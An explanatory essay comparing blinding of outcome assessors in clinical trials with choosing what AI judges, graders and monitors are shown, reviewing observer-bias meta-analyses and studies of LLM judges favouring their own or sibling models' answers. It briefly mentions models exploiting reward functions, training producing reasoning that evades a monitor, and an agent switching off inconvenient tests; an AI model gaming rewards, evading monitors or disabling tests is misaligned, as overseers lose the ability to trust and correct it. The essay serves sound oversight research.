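# What AI Overseers Should Not Be Shown: Lessons from Blinding in Clinical Trials

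## Blinded assessors in trials and overseers of AI systems

Blinding, also called masking, means withholding a fact from someone so that it cannot influence their judgement. In clinical trials, the person who records whether a patient has improved often does not know which treatment the patient received, because knowing it can change what that person records. Similarly, in artificial intelligence (AI), language models, the systems behind chatbots, now score and check the work of other language models, and their verdicts can shift with facts that have little to do with the quality of the work, such as who produced it or what will follow from a bad mark. Developers choose what these AI overseers read and could leave out some of those facts, as trialists do.

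### How a trial hides the treatment

A randomised trial compares treatments by randomly assigning patients to groups, called arms. One arm might receive a new drug and the other a placebo, an inert pill that looks the same. Assignment is random if each patient has a known probability of receiving each treatment and nobody can predict which one they will get. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting such trials, does not accept alternating between treatments, or assigning them by hospital number or date of birth, as random, because staff can work out which treatment comes next. Random assignment makes the arms alike, on average, in every characteristic patients had beforehand, including those nobody thought to measure. If the arms later differ, the cause is the treatment, chance, or something that happened after assignment.

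After patients have been randomly assigned to treatments, an outcome assessor determines how each one has fared, such as whether a wound has closed or how bad a tremor is. An assessor who knows that a patient got the new drug, and who hopes the drug works, may give a borderline tremor the milder score. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) defines observer bias as a systematic influence of the assessor's conscious or unconscious predispositions on the assessment, often in favour of the experimental treatment. It is also called detection bias or ascertainment bias. Carelessness is a different fault because it adds random error to the scores in both arms without favouring either.

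Researchers disagree about how much a lack of blinding usually shifts a trial's results. Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured a substantial shift, but *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. There is less dispute that a shift is more likely in outcomes that depend on the assessor's judgment, such as pain scores, than in death from any cause, which leaves almost no room for judgment.

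The CONSORT commentary credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use of blinding in an experiment. He showed that mesmerism, a fashionable 18th-century healing technique, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it. A modern case closer to AI oversight comes from cancer medicine. In a blinded independent central review, a committee outside the treating hospital judges whether a patient's disease has progressed, without knowing which trial arm the patient is in. Brown, Msaouel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology*, point out that such a review is especially useful where the treatment cannot be hidden from the patient and the doctor. It also helps where an attempt to hide the treatment has failed, because a drug's side effects can give it away. Such a side effect is a leak, a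 route by which someone can infer the masked fact.

Blinding is easy to confuse with allocation concealment, which hides the next assignment from the staff who enrol patients. A doctor who knows that the next place is in the placebo arm may hold back a very sick patient until a treatment place comes up, so the arms differ before treatment begins. Trials prevent this with a central telephone or computer system, or with numbered, sealed, opaque envelopes. One trial lined its envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read them against a strong light. Trialists can always conceal the sequence until allocation, but blinding, which starts after that, is sometimes impossible. For example, a patient can tell whether a blood sample is being taken from the ear or the thumb.

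AI evaluation has both problems. An engineer who knows which model will be tested next could choose easier tasks for it, and masking the overseer would not fix that.

### Why trialists stopped trusting "double-blind"

Many trial reports describe blinding only as "double-blind", which readers take to mean that two groups did not know the treatment, though it is less clear which two. *Who knew?* (Lang and Stroup, 2020) cites a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups that they believed a double-blind trial blinds. The CONSORT commentary reports that the people who had run 200 "double-blind" trials gave 18 combinations when asked whom they had really blinded, and that in roughly one trial in five the patients, the care providers or the data collectors had known the treatment. Lang and Stroup count 11 groups that a trial might blind, including pharmacists, statisticians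 and the writers of the manuscript, which makes 55 possible pairs.

An effective remedy is to state who was blinded and what they were not told. Under CONSORT 2025, trialists should report who was blinded after allocation and how. Lang and Stroup want every report of a blinded trial to include a standard table, with a row for each group and columns for the information withheld, how it was withheld, and whether the blinding broke down. In their model table, the outcome assessors do not know the treatment, the purpose of the study, or the characteristics of the patients, whom they see only as numbers.

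The same discipline would suit AI, where reports are even vaguer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) contrasts clinical trials, in which someone decides in advance what an assessor may know, with evaluations of language models, in which researchers often do not report what the judging model was shown.

### What an overseer reads

An overseer is any person or AI system that checks an AI system's work or conduct. Three kinds matter here. A judge scores or ranks finished outputs. A grader also gives scores, but those scores are used to train the model being scored. A monitor reads the actions or reasoning of an AI agent, often while the agent is still working, and flags errors or misconduct. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending email. Not everyone uses these terms the same way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals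 for AI agents* uses "grader" for any logic that scores an agent, including human experts and simple automatic tests.

This work is handed to machines mainly because there is too much of it for people to do. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, considers it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to manually review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer.

Code review makes a convenient running example. Suppose that a website has a bug which lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. A coding agent gets the job of fixing it and writes a patch, a set of changes to the program. A second model, the reviewer, reads the patch and either approves or rejects it. Besides the patch, a good deal of other material could land in front of the reviewer:

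- The task: the bug report, and perhaps the rules that the agent had to follow. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, observe that standard templates for AI judges have a place for the user's request but none for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- The output or actions: the patch itself, and possibly a log of every command that the agent ran. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. The agent may write that it has fixed the bug, while the outcome is whether an empty password still opens an account.
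- The agent's reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats reading it as an alternative to watching only actions and outputs. *Monitoring monitorability*, a related research paper, also mentions the agent's internal neural activations as something a monitor might observe, though these are numbers and a reviewer of text would need a tool to translate them.
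- A reference answer: here, a patch that experienced programmers have already accepted. Its standing matters as well as its presence. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, distinguish a reference that is absent, one that the monitor must treat as unverified, one that comes certified as correct, and one that arrives only after the monitor has committed to a verdict.
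- Authorship: which model or person wrote the patch. Nobody has to state it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separate explicit attribution ("you wrote this") from the implicit kind, in which the patch simply sits in the conversation where the reviewer's own earlier reply would be. The implicit kind is common, since coding agents often review their own patches.
- Earlier verdicts: a note that another reviewer has approved the patch, or a discussion among several agents about it.
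- The use of the verdict: whether approval sends the patch straight to the live website, and whether rejection means that someone will retrain or replace its author.

The same reviewer can be a judge, a grader or a monitor. It is a judge when the team only wants to know which of two patches is better, a grader when its scores feed into the coding agent's training, and a monitor when it watches the agent's commands as they run. The last item on the list differs between these roles, even when the patch is the same.

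### The correspondence

For a single masked fact, such as authorship, the trial and the code review line up well.

| | Clinical trial | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Person who records how the patient fared | AI reviewer |
| Subject | Patient | Patch, or the agent that wrote it |
| Masked fact | Treatment arm | Which model wrote the patch |
| Leak | A side effect typical of the drug | A coding habit typical of the model |
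| Test | Ask assessors to guess the arm, or compare blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients | Ask the reviewer to guess the author, or compare its verdicts on the same patch with and without the name |

The distinction between objective and subjective outcomes also applies to overseeing AI. An automatic test that tries to log in with an empty password is like death from any cause in a clinical trial, because it either succeeds or fails no matter who wrote the patch. Judging whether the patch is clear, safe and consistent with the rest of the program is more like scoring pain, because knowing who wrote it can influence the overseer's judgment.

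The effect of blinding is easier to measure in AI overseers than in doctors. A doctor who has assessed a patient without knowing the treatment cannot forget that assessment and start again with the treatment revealed, so trials that compare blinded and unblinded assessments generally need two sets of assessors. A model can read the same patch in two separate sessions, once without the added fact and once with it, and have no memory of the first reading. Any systematic difference between the verdicts in this paired test comes from the added fact. Guerra and colleagues design their experiment this way and cite the blinded trial assessor as a precedent.

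A few researchers have borrowed the idea of masking for AI overseers, but it is not an established discipline. Moustgaard and colleagues note that blinding has been an accepted principle of trial design since around 1950, and trialists still argue about when it matters. Evidence from medical trials can't prove that a given mask will help an AI reviewer, but it can suggest what to try and which mistakes to expect. It is a poor guide in three places.

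A trial usually masks one fact, the treatment each patient was assigned, and that assignment is random. Because nothing about the patient determined the treatment, hiding it deprives the assessor of no information about how ill the patient was at the start. Trials sometimes hide more (pathologists and radiologists often read images without the patient's age or history, according to Lang and Stroup), but the treatment is still the main thing they hide. Code review has no single main fact to hide. With the patch always visible, the other six inputs on the list allow 64 combinations of shown and hidden. These inputs are also not normally assigned at random. If a team sends its hardest bugs to its strongest model, the author's name also carries information about the difficulty of the job. A researcher can attach names to patches at random, but only in an experiment.

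If a drug works, knowing a patient's arm helps predict how the patient will fare. The assessor must still ignore it, because the trial is meant to find out whether the drug works. This reasoning also applies to a team comparing two coding models, since a reviewer that rates a patch higher because of its author's reputation has assumed that the model with the better reputation writes better code. But it does not apply to a team that only wants to keep bad code off its website, which has good reason to look harder at a patch if its author has a record of switching off inconvenient tests.

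Other inputs are evidence in an even stronger sense, because the reviewer cannot do its job without them. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that retrieved three passages about building costs and then told a user that it could not determine from them the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault with it in three separate runs. When the judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range. Withholding the passages would have hidden the error without preventing any bias.

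The last difference is that a model in training learns from its scores, while a patient does not. Training adjusts the model to produce more of whatever the grader marked highly, whether or not the developers wanted it. OpenAI reports that its more capable models have become increasingly adept at exploiting flaws in the reward functions that score them, and Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Training can also undermine blinding. Suppose that a grader favours patches from its own model family and the developers remove the authors' names. Any quirk of style that still reveals the family will earn a higher score, so training could unintentionally strengthen it. Blinding in trials also weakens as side effects appear and doctors adjust doses, but patients are not rewarded for revealing their treatment. Guerra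 and colleagues raise a related worry about unblinded overseers. If a judge's ratings depend on what other agents have said about an answer, and those ratings serve as rewards, the model in training may learn the same dependence.

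## How much knowing the treatment changes an assessor's verdict

The disagreement about observer bias follows a difference in method. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a substantial shift when they compared two assessors of the same patients, one who knew the treatment and one who did not. Moustgaard and colleagues found no shift on average when they compared whole trials that blinded their assessors with similar trials that did not. Three researchers, including Hróbjartsson, worked on both kinds of study, so the conflict did not come from rival camps.

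### Two assessors, the same patients

Suppose nurses who know which patients received a new dressing judge that it heals wounds faster, and blinded nurses in another trial find a smaller benefit. The nurses' knowledge may explain the gap, but so may sicker patients or sloppier randomisation in one of the trials. If a blinded and an unblinded nurse judge the same wounds within one trial, differences in patients or randomisation can't explain a gap between their verdicts.

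Few trials have both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same outcome. For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues examined 537 publications and found 21 usable trials, covering 4,391 patients. They excluded trials in which the two assessors could see each other's results, and trials in which the blinding had clearly failed, for example because X-rays showed a ceramic material that only the new treatment used.

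A binary outcome has two possible values, such as healed or not healed. The odds of failure in one arm are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio divides the odds in the treated arm by the odds in the control arm, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. The reviewers calculated it twice for each trial, once from each set of assessors, and compared the two:

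ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. In an invented trial of a wound dressing with 100 patients in each arm, blinded assessors find 40 unhealed wounds in each arm, so the odds ratio is 1 and the dressing shows no benefit. The unblinded assessors agree about every control patient, but they judge ten of the treated wounds healed that the blinded assessors judged unhealed. That leaves 30 unhealed wounds in the treated arm against 40 in the control arm, so the odds ratio falls to 0.64 and the dressing seems to work.

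The ratio of odds ratios in this example is 0.64, the same as the average Hróbjartsson and colleagues found across the 21 real trials. The 95% confidence interval for that average, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.43 to 0.96. They describe the average as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio. When the same data are expressed as relative risks, which compare the proportions of patients who failed, the exaggeration is 22%.

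The unblinded assessors were more lenient than their blinded colleagues in both arms, recording 18% fewer failures among control patients and 35% fewer among treated ones. The bias therefore came from extra leniency toward treated patients, not from marking down the controls. It is easy to miss because the two assessors' differing verdicts might look like ordinary disagreement between professionals. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, they gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients. In a typical trial, changing the verdicts on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

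The 2013 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues covers measurement scales, such as scores for tremor or wrinkle depth, and pools 16 trials with 2,854 patients. The effect of a treatment is the difference between the two arms' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. Blinded assessors put the average effect at -0.34, where negative values favour the treatment. Unblinded assessors added another -0.23 (95% CI -0.40 to -0.06), an exaggeration of 68%. That percentage is very uncertain (interval 14% to 230%) and depends on how well the treatment works. The same shift would inflate a large effect of 0.8 by 29% and more than double a small effect of 0.2.

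Training assessors until they agree does not prevent this bias. The largest bias in the 2013 review came from a wrinkle-filler trial that used a scale with a reported agreement coefficient of 0.87 out of a possible 1. The investigators who had treated the patients still rated the benefit more than one standard deviation higher than the blinded assessors did.

In the wrinkle trial, the treating investigators inspected faces in person while the blinded assessors looked at photographs, so the two groups differed in method as well as in what they knew. Procedures differed in some way in ten of the 16 trials, and the average shift in those was -0.30. In the six trials where both groups used the same procedure, it was only -0.09 (-0.24 to 0.06). Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not think these differences had influenced the result, and the intervals are too wide to tell whether they had. Still,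 some of the overall 0.23 shift could come from how the assessors looked at the patients.

A companion review by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, covers trials that measure the time until an event, such as a disease getting worse. It compares unblinded and blinded assessors' hazard ratios, which measure how fast events occur in one arm relative to the other. In seven trials that tested a new treatment against a standard comparison, such as a placebo, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). Four other trials tested an oral drug for a viral eye infection against the same drug given intravenously. There the unblinded assessors understated the oral drug's benefit, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), presumably because they expected less from a pill than from a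 drip. Pooling all 11 trials gives 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), because the opposite biases partly cancel.

### The multiple sclerosis trial

Trialists often illustrate observer bias with a multiple sclerosis trial by Noseworthy and colleagues, who published its main results in 1991 and an analysis of its blinding in 1994. The trial compared two experimental treatments, involving plasma exchange and the drug cyclophosphamide, with a placebo in 168 patients. Both blinded and unblinded neurologists examined the patients and scored their disability on a scale from 0 to 10. Plasma exchange had a statistically significant benefit according to the unblinded neurologists but not the blinded ones, so the trial could have been mistaken for a success if it had used only unblinded scores.

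The case is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In their 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that the discrepancy appeared for only one of the two experimental treatments, and not consistently over time. When they reanalysed the trial with a binary outcome, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.81 (0.40 to 1.61), and reclassifying two of 140 patients would have removed the bias. In the 2013 review, the shift on the disability scale at 12 months was -0.16 (-0.65 to 0.34). Both intervals are consistent with no bias.

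These reanalyses do not show that the neurologists were unbiased either, because they pooled the two experimental treatments, which would dilute a bias confined to one of them. But if one group of assessors finds a significant result and another does not, that is poor evidence that the groups differed much, because a small difference can make a borderline result significant.

### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded trials

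Moustgaard and colleagues used the other method in their MetaBLIND study. They selected meta-analyses that included both blinded and unblinded trials. Each meta-analysis pools trials that address the same medical question, so they compared the results of blinded and unblinded trials within each one, then averaged these comparisons across meta-analyses.

MetaBLIND's full dataset of 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials also covers the blinding of patients and care providers. Its result for observers who judge subjective outcomes comes from 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, about half of them blinded. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.86 to 1.18. On average, the unblinded trials did not report larger benefits than the blinded ones.

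The ratio also did not fall as outcomes required more judgment, though it should have if knowing the treatment makes observers more generous towards it. It was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgment, such as heart rate, 1.05 for those in the middle, and 1.10 for those that needed the most, such as a depression score. All three intervals include 1, so this is not evidence of a reversed trend.

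Results already conflicted before MetaBLIND. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), Page and colleagues pooled four earlier studies that compared different trials and got a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), though these studies mixed objective and subjective outcomes. They also reported the three reviews by Hróbjartsson's team, all of which showed exaggeration. Moustgaard and colleagues, surprised by the MetaBLIND result, asked for a replication and advised trialists to keep blinding in the meantime.

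### How both results can be true

The two bodies of evidence cover different trials. In the 2012 review, 15 of the 21 trials tested surgery or another procedure, and none blinded the person who gave the treatment. The unblinded assessor in such trials was sometimes the surgeon or doctor who had treated the patient and had an obvious reason to see success. Of the 397 trials behind MetaBLIND's result, about half tested drugs and only four tested surgery. Trials that use two sets of assessors are also rare, and the people who run them may have some reason to suspect bias.

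MetaBLIND has a selection problem. If researchers in a field consider blinding so important that every trial has it, there are no unblinded trials to compare, so MetaBLIND can't include that field. Moustgaard and colleagues add that meta-analysts may be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when the two groups give similar results.

Confounding is also a problem, because nobody assigns trials at random to blind their assessors. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. Poor concealment can itself exaggerate benefits, so this imbalance should make a lack of blinding look worse than it is, but adjusting for it hardly changed the result. Moustgaard and colleagues also describe a confounder that would have the opposite effect. Pragmatic trials, which admit a wide range of patients and do little to make them stick to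 the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Those smaller benefits could offset an exaggeration by unblinded observers.

Comparing separate trials can also give an implausibly large difference. The 2013 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues cites an analysis of strength training for older adults in which the average effect was -0.88 in 54 trials with unblinded assessors and -0.23 in 19 trials with blinded ones. The gap of 0.65 is almost three times the average shift in trials where both kinds of assessor rated the same patients. Some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the trials.

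Misclassifying trials as blinded or unblinded would pull MetaBLIND's ratio towards 1. Many reports are vague about who was blinded, and an assessor who started out blinded may have guessed the treatment from its side effects. Moustgaard and colleagues wrote to trial authors about doubtful cases and got 28 replies to 54 enquiries.

The estimates are also imprecise enough that their intervals overlap, at ratios from 0.86 to 0.96. An average exaggeration anywhere from 4% to 14% would be compatible with both MetaBLIND and the 2012 review, although trials this different may not share a single average.

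Finally, biases in opposite directions can cancel out. An equal mix of trials with the two ratios from the 2014 review, 0.73 and 1.33, would average about 0.99, even though the assessors in every trial were biased. The eye infection trials show one way the direction can reverse. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that it may also reverse when conscientious assessors who know the treatment overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves, and so favour the control. If biases run both ways, the results of unblinded trials should be more scattered than those of blinded trials. Moustgaard and colleagues looked for this but had too little information to tell.

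The trials with two sets of assessors are better evidence than MetaBLIND that knowing the treatment can change a verdict, because both sets judged the same patients. But they are a poor guide to how much that knowledge distorts an ordinary drug trial, and MetaBLIND is more useful for estimating this.

### Studies since MetaBLIND

Later work has not resolved the conflict. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of blinding. For unblinded assessors of binary outcomes, three studies that made the comparison within trials gave a combined ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), and twelve that compared different trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). The two methods seem to agree, but Pitre and colleagues have low confidence in the comparison between trials because few of the underlying studies dealt with confounding. After adjustment the ratio was 1.04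 (0.88 to 1.22), but that figure comes entirely from MetaBLIND, a single study with 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, so it does not independently confirm MetaBLIND's result.

The closest thing to a replication concerns side effects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, compared trials that used the same kind of drug, dose and control. Across 858 trials, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07), a more precise null result than MetaBLIND's. However, they counted trials that gave no information about blinding as unblinded. If many of these had blinded their assessors, the comparison would miss a real difference. The study did find an effect when patients or care providers knew the treatment. The ratio was 0.68 in both cases, meaning that these trials recorded relatively fewer harms from the drug.

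Cancer trials show that the effect of knowing the treatment depends on what the assessor has to judge. Brown and colleagues found 45 trials that used a blinded central review to check their main analysis of whether the disease had progressed. The overall conclusions agreed in 35 trials and disagreed in one, and nine did not report the comparison clearly. This is reassuring, but two analyses can reach the same conclusion and still differ on the size of the benefit. By contrast, one of the studies in the review by Pitre and colleagues found that local investigators in phase 2 cancer trials, which are smaller and earlier, significantly overestimated how many patients had responded to treatment.

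### Applying the paired design to AI

A team can best test whether its AI code reviewer favours patches from a well-known model by having it review the same patches with and without the author's name. Researchers have begun to use this paired design on AI judges. Comparing the reviewer's approval rate with that of another team, which hides who wrote each patch, would repeat MetaBLIND's difficulties on a small scale, since the two teams probably have different bugs, coding agents and standards.

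The medical reviews suggest that the team should keep everything except the name the same, including the instructions and the format of the patch. Otherwise the test has the same flaw as a trial in which one set of assessors sees photographs and the other examines patients in person. The team should also check which way the verdicts change, not just how many do. In the invented wound trial, the two sets of assessors agreed on 95% of patients, yet all ten disagreements favoured the treatment. A reviewer that gives the same verdict on 95% of patches with and without the name could be just as biased.

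The test also has to be large enough. In their 2012 review, Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against validating unblinded assessments by having a blinded assessor check a sample of the patients, because these checks have too little statistical power. In a spot check of 50 patches, a shift affecting 3% of verdicts would appear as one or two changes, too few to distinguish from the reviewer's normal inconsistency. Trialists have to pay for a second examination of every patient, but a second reading by an AI reviewer is cheap, so the team can often run the comparison on every patch.

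Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their 36% figure to correct even another medical trial, because neither the size nor the direction of the bias in a given trial is predictable. There is even less reason to apply it to a language model, which has no patients of its own and whose leanings come from its training. The team would have to measure the bias separately for each reviewer and each kind of task. It should also report those results separately, because a reviewer that is too lenient with a famous model's security fixes and too harsh on its page designs could show no bias on average.

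## Hiding who did the work and what the verdict will cause

Who wrote a patch doesn't affect whether it fixes a login bug. An AI reviewer's verdict should therefore not depend on the author's name, or on whether a bad mark will get the author retrained. Both facts look easy to hide, since a team can delete a name or a sentence from what the reviewer reads.

Deleting the author's name may not be enough to hide who wrote a patch. The reviewer may respond to a familiar style, or may have just written the patch in the same conversation. Researchers have studied the label, the style and the position in the conversation separately, and masking one can leave the others in place.

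### Self-preference when the names are hidden

A judge that usually picks its own answer over a rival's may be biased, or it may simply write better answers. To separate the two, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They took 620 clinical questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, in a random order and without names. The main measure is:

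Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive figure means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Writing good answers does not by itself raise the figure, because every judge should rank a good answer high.

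All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% CI 1.18 to 1.26). The preference ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Simpler measures would have missed some of this. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it preferred them in only 18.8% of comparisons with a rival. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher, presumably because it marked the other models' answers even more strictly.

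Answer Rank Bias has its own weakness, a ceiling for strong models. Claude Opus 5's bias of +0.97 is below average, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second, and it preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons. Its bias could hardly have been larger, so the figure is not evidence that Opus is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with each answer labelled by the model that wrote it. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, a change of -0.094 positions (-0.148 to -0.040). The self-preference was already there without any names, so deleting them would not have reduced it. Side effects occasionally reveal which treatment a patient received in a drug trial, but here the identifying information is in the answer itself, which the judge has to read.

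The bias also persisted when the judges received no scoring criteria (+1.26 on 100 questions). It was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when they ranked simulated consultations with patients. The study lacks a ranking by doctors. If a model correctly identifies a merit in its own answer that the other seven judges overlook, Answer Rank Bias counts that as self-preference.

### Recognition or taste

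A judge might favour an anonymous answer because it recognises the answer as its own. Or it might judge answers by the same standards it uses when writing them, and would like the answer whoever had written it.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could recognize their own text. Results varied greatly with the subject and format, and the models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they saw one alone. Much of their apparent skill came from a tendency to identify whichever text they rated higher as their own. When a stronger model had written the other text, some fell below chance because they picked that text. This tendency doesn't explain all of the results, since in one version of the two-text test, the fitted results put 21 of 23 model configurations above chance against a model of equal standing on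 a public leaderboard.

They also trained three models to recognise their own text and then had them rank answers to general instructions. After training on pairs of texts, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 positions and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down in most versions of the training. When they then trained GPT-OSS to claim Qwen's text as its own, it moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 positions, so learning to treat a text as its own can change how a model ranks it even when another model wrote it. This suggests that a developer could accidentally strengthen self-preference by training a model on a related task, though it doesn't show that untrained judges work the same way.

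Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing from the task. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences and repeated the exercise 30 times, for 300 selections in total. The models wrote nothing new, so prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

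The same ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale without being told who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores, mostly because some models chose well and nearly every judge scored their selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found a self-preference of +0.003 points (-0.05 to 0.06).

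That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With all ten judges included, it was +0.18, though another analysis of all ten that allowed the bias to differ between judges found no significant average bias either. That analysis found large differences between the judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others did the opposite.

On average, models did not favor the story elements they had chosen themselves, as they should have if self-preference were only consistent taste. This suggests that self-preference depends on something in written text, such as phrasing, layout or how an argument is structured, but I don't think this is strong evidence.

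The models chose the elements for their usefulness in a story but scored them for qualities such as originality and coherence, so the preferences behind their choices may never have matched those behind their scores.

Whatever the cause, models from the same company also seem to favor each other's answers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges placed the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't isolate how models rank their siblings' answers. But if siblings had been impartial, including them would have roughly halved the self-preference effect, and it barely changed. Together, the self-preference and family averages imply that a sibling raised an answer by about 1.2 positions compared with judges from other families. GPT-5.6 Terra would therefore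 be a poor choice as an independent judge of GPT-5.6 Sol's work.

### How much of the bias is an artefact

Some studies measure self-preference by how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object that a model which could not solve a maths problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will often vote for the wrong one, whoever wrote it.

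Their correction swaps the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question, and leaves the opposing answer as it was:

excess self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems with an average probability of 32.9%. Its excess was -4.7 percentage points, meaning that it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

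The remaining 10.4% is concentrated in certain models and tasks, and several of the larger models kept a substantial bias. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points on the maths problems, and Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Self-preference also remained in translation and instruction-following tasks. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges.

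The correction may also remove too much. If the substitute answer comes from the judge's own family, subtracting it also removes any preference for that family's style.

The objection is weaker against the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. This would look like self-preference in Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers the other judges ranked about seventh, and like the opposite in Claude Opus 5, whose answers they ranked about second. These errors cancel out over all eight models, so random ranking cannot produce an average of +1.22. Confusion may explain some of the Qwen models' bias, but it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus favoured themselves.

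Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality differently, by pairing answers that two outside models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in such a pair, whichever answer came first, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both.

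Of 20 AI judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The method relies on AI judges to decide which answers are equally good, and human experts agreed with those decisions in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

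As with doctors, the bias can go in either direction, so a team can't correct for self-preference by taking a fixed amount off every judge's marks for its own model.

### What a stated label changes

Chae and colleagues also tested the effect of labels. For each judge, they paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled as the work of "another language model". The labels named no model, so a famous name could not affect the result.

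Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, regardless of who had really chosen them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. Compared with their scores without labels, six gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for those labelled as its own.

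The effect was weaker and less consistent when the judges scored research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12 points.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used a subtler label, the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each marked four of Popov's own texts out of 10, under six filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". Naming the judge's own model family in the filename, rather than a rival, changed the mark by an average of -0.04 for Sol, -0.10 for Sonnet and +0.05 for Argon.

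Scores for some individual texts shifted more than those averages. Sonnet marked one text 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower.

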